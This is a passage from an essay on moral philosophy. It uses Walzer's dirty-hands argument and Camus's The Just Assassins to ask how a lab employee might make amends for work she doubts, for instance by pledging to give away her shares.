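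It is hard to say when she has done enough. Walzer distrusts politicians who talk about how much their decisions make them suffer, because they are choosing their own penalty. He prefers the idea behind Albert Camus's play *The Just Assassins*, whose heroes kill for a cause and accept execution for it. Walzer thinks death is too extreme, but he likes the principle that a definite wrong calls for a definite penalty, after which a person's hands are about as clean as they can be. He admits that there is usually nobody to impose the penalty on a politician, and the same is true of a lab employee who has broken no law. She could at least ask people who had no part in the work what they would expect of her. If she decides before she joins that she will give her shares away afterwards, she should ask herself whether she is planning to make amends or just using the plan to give herself permission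 to join.
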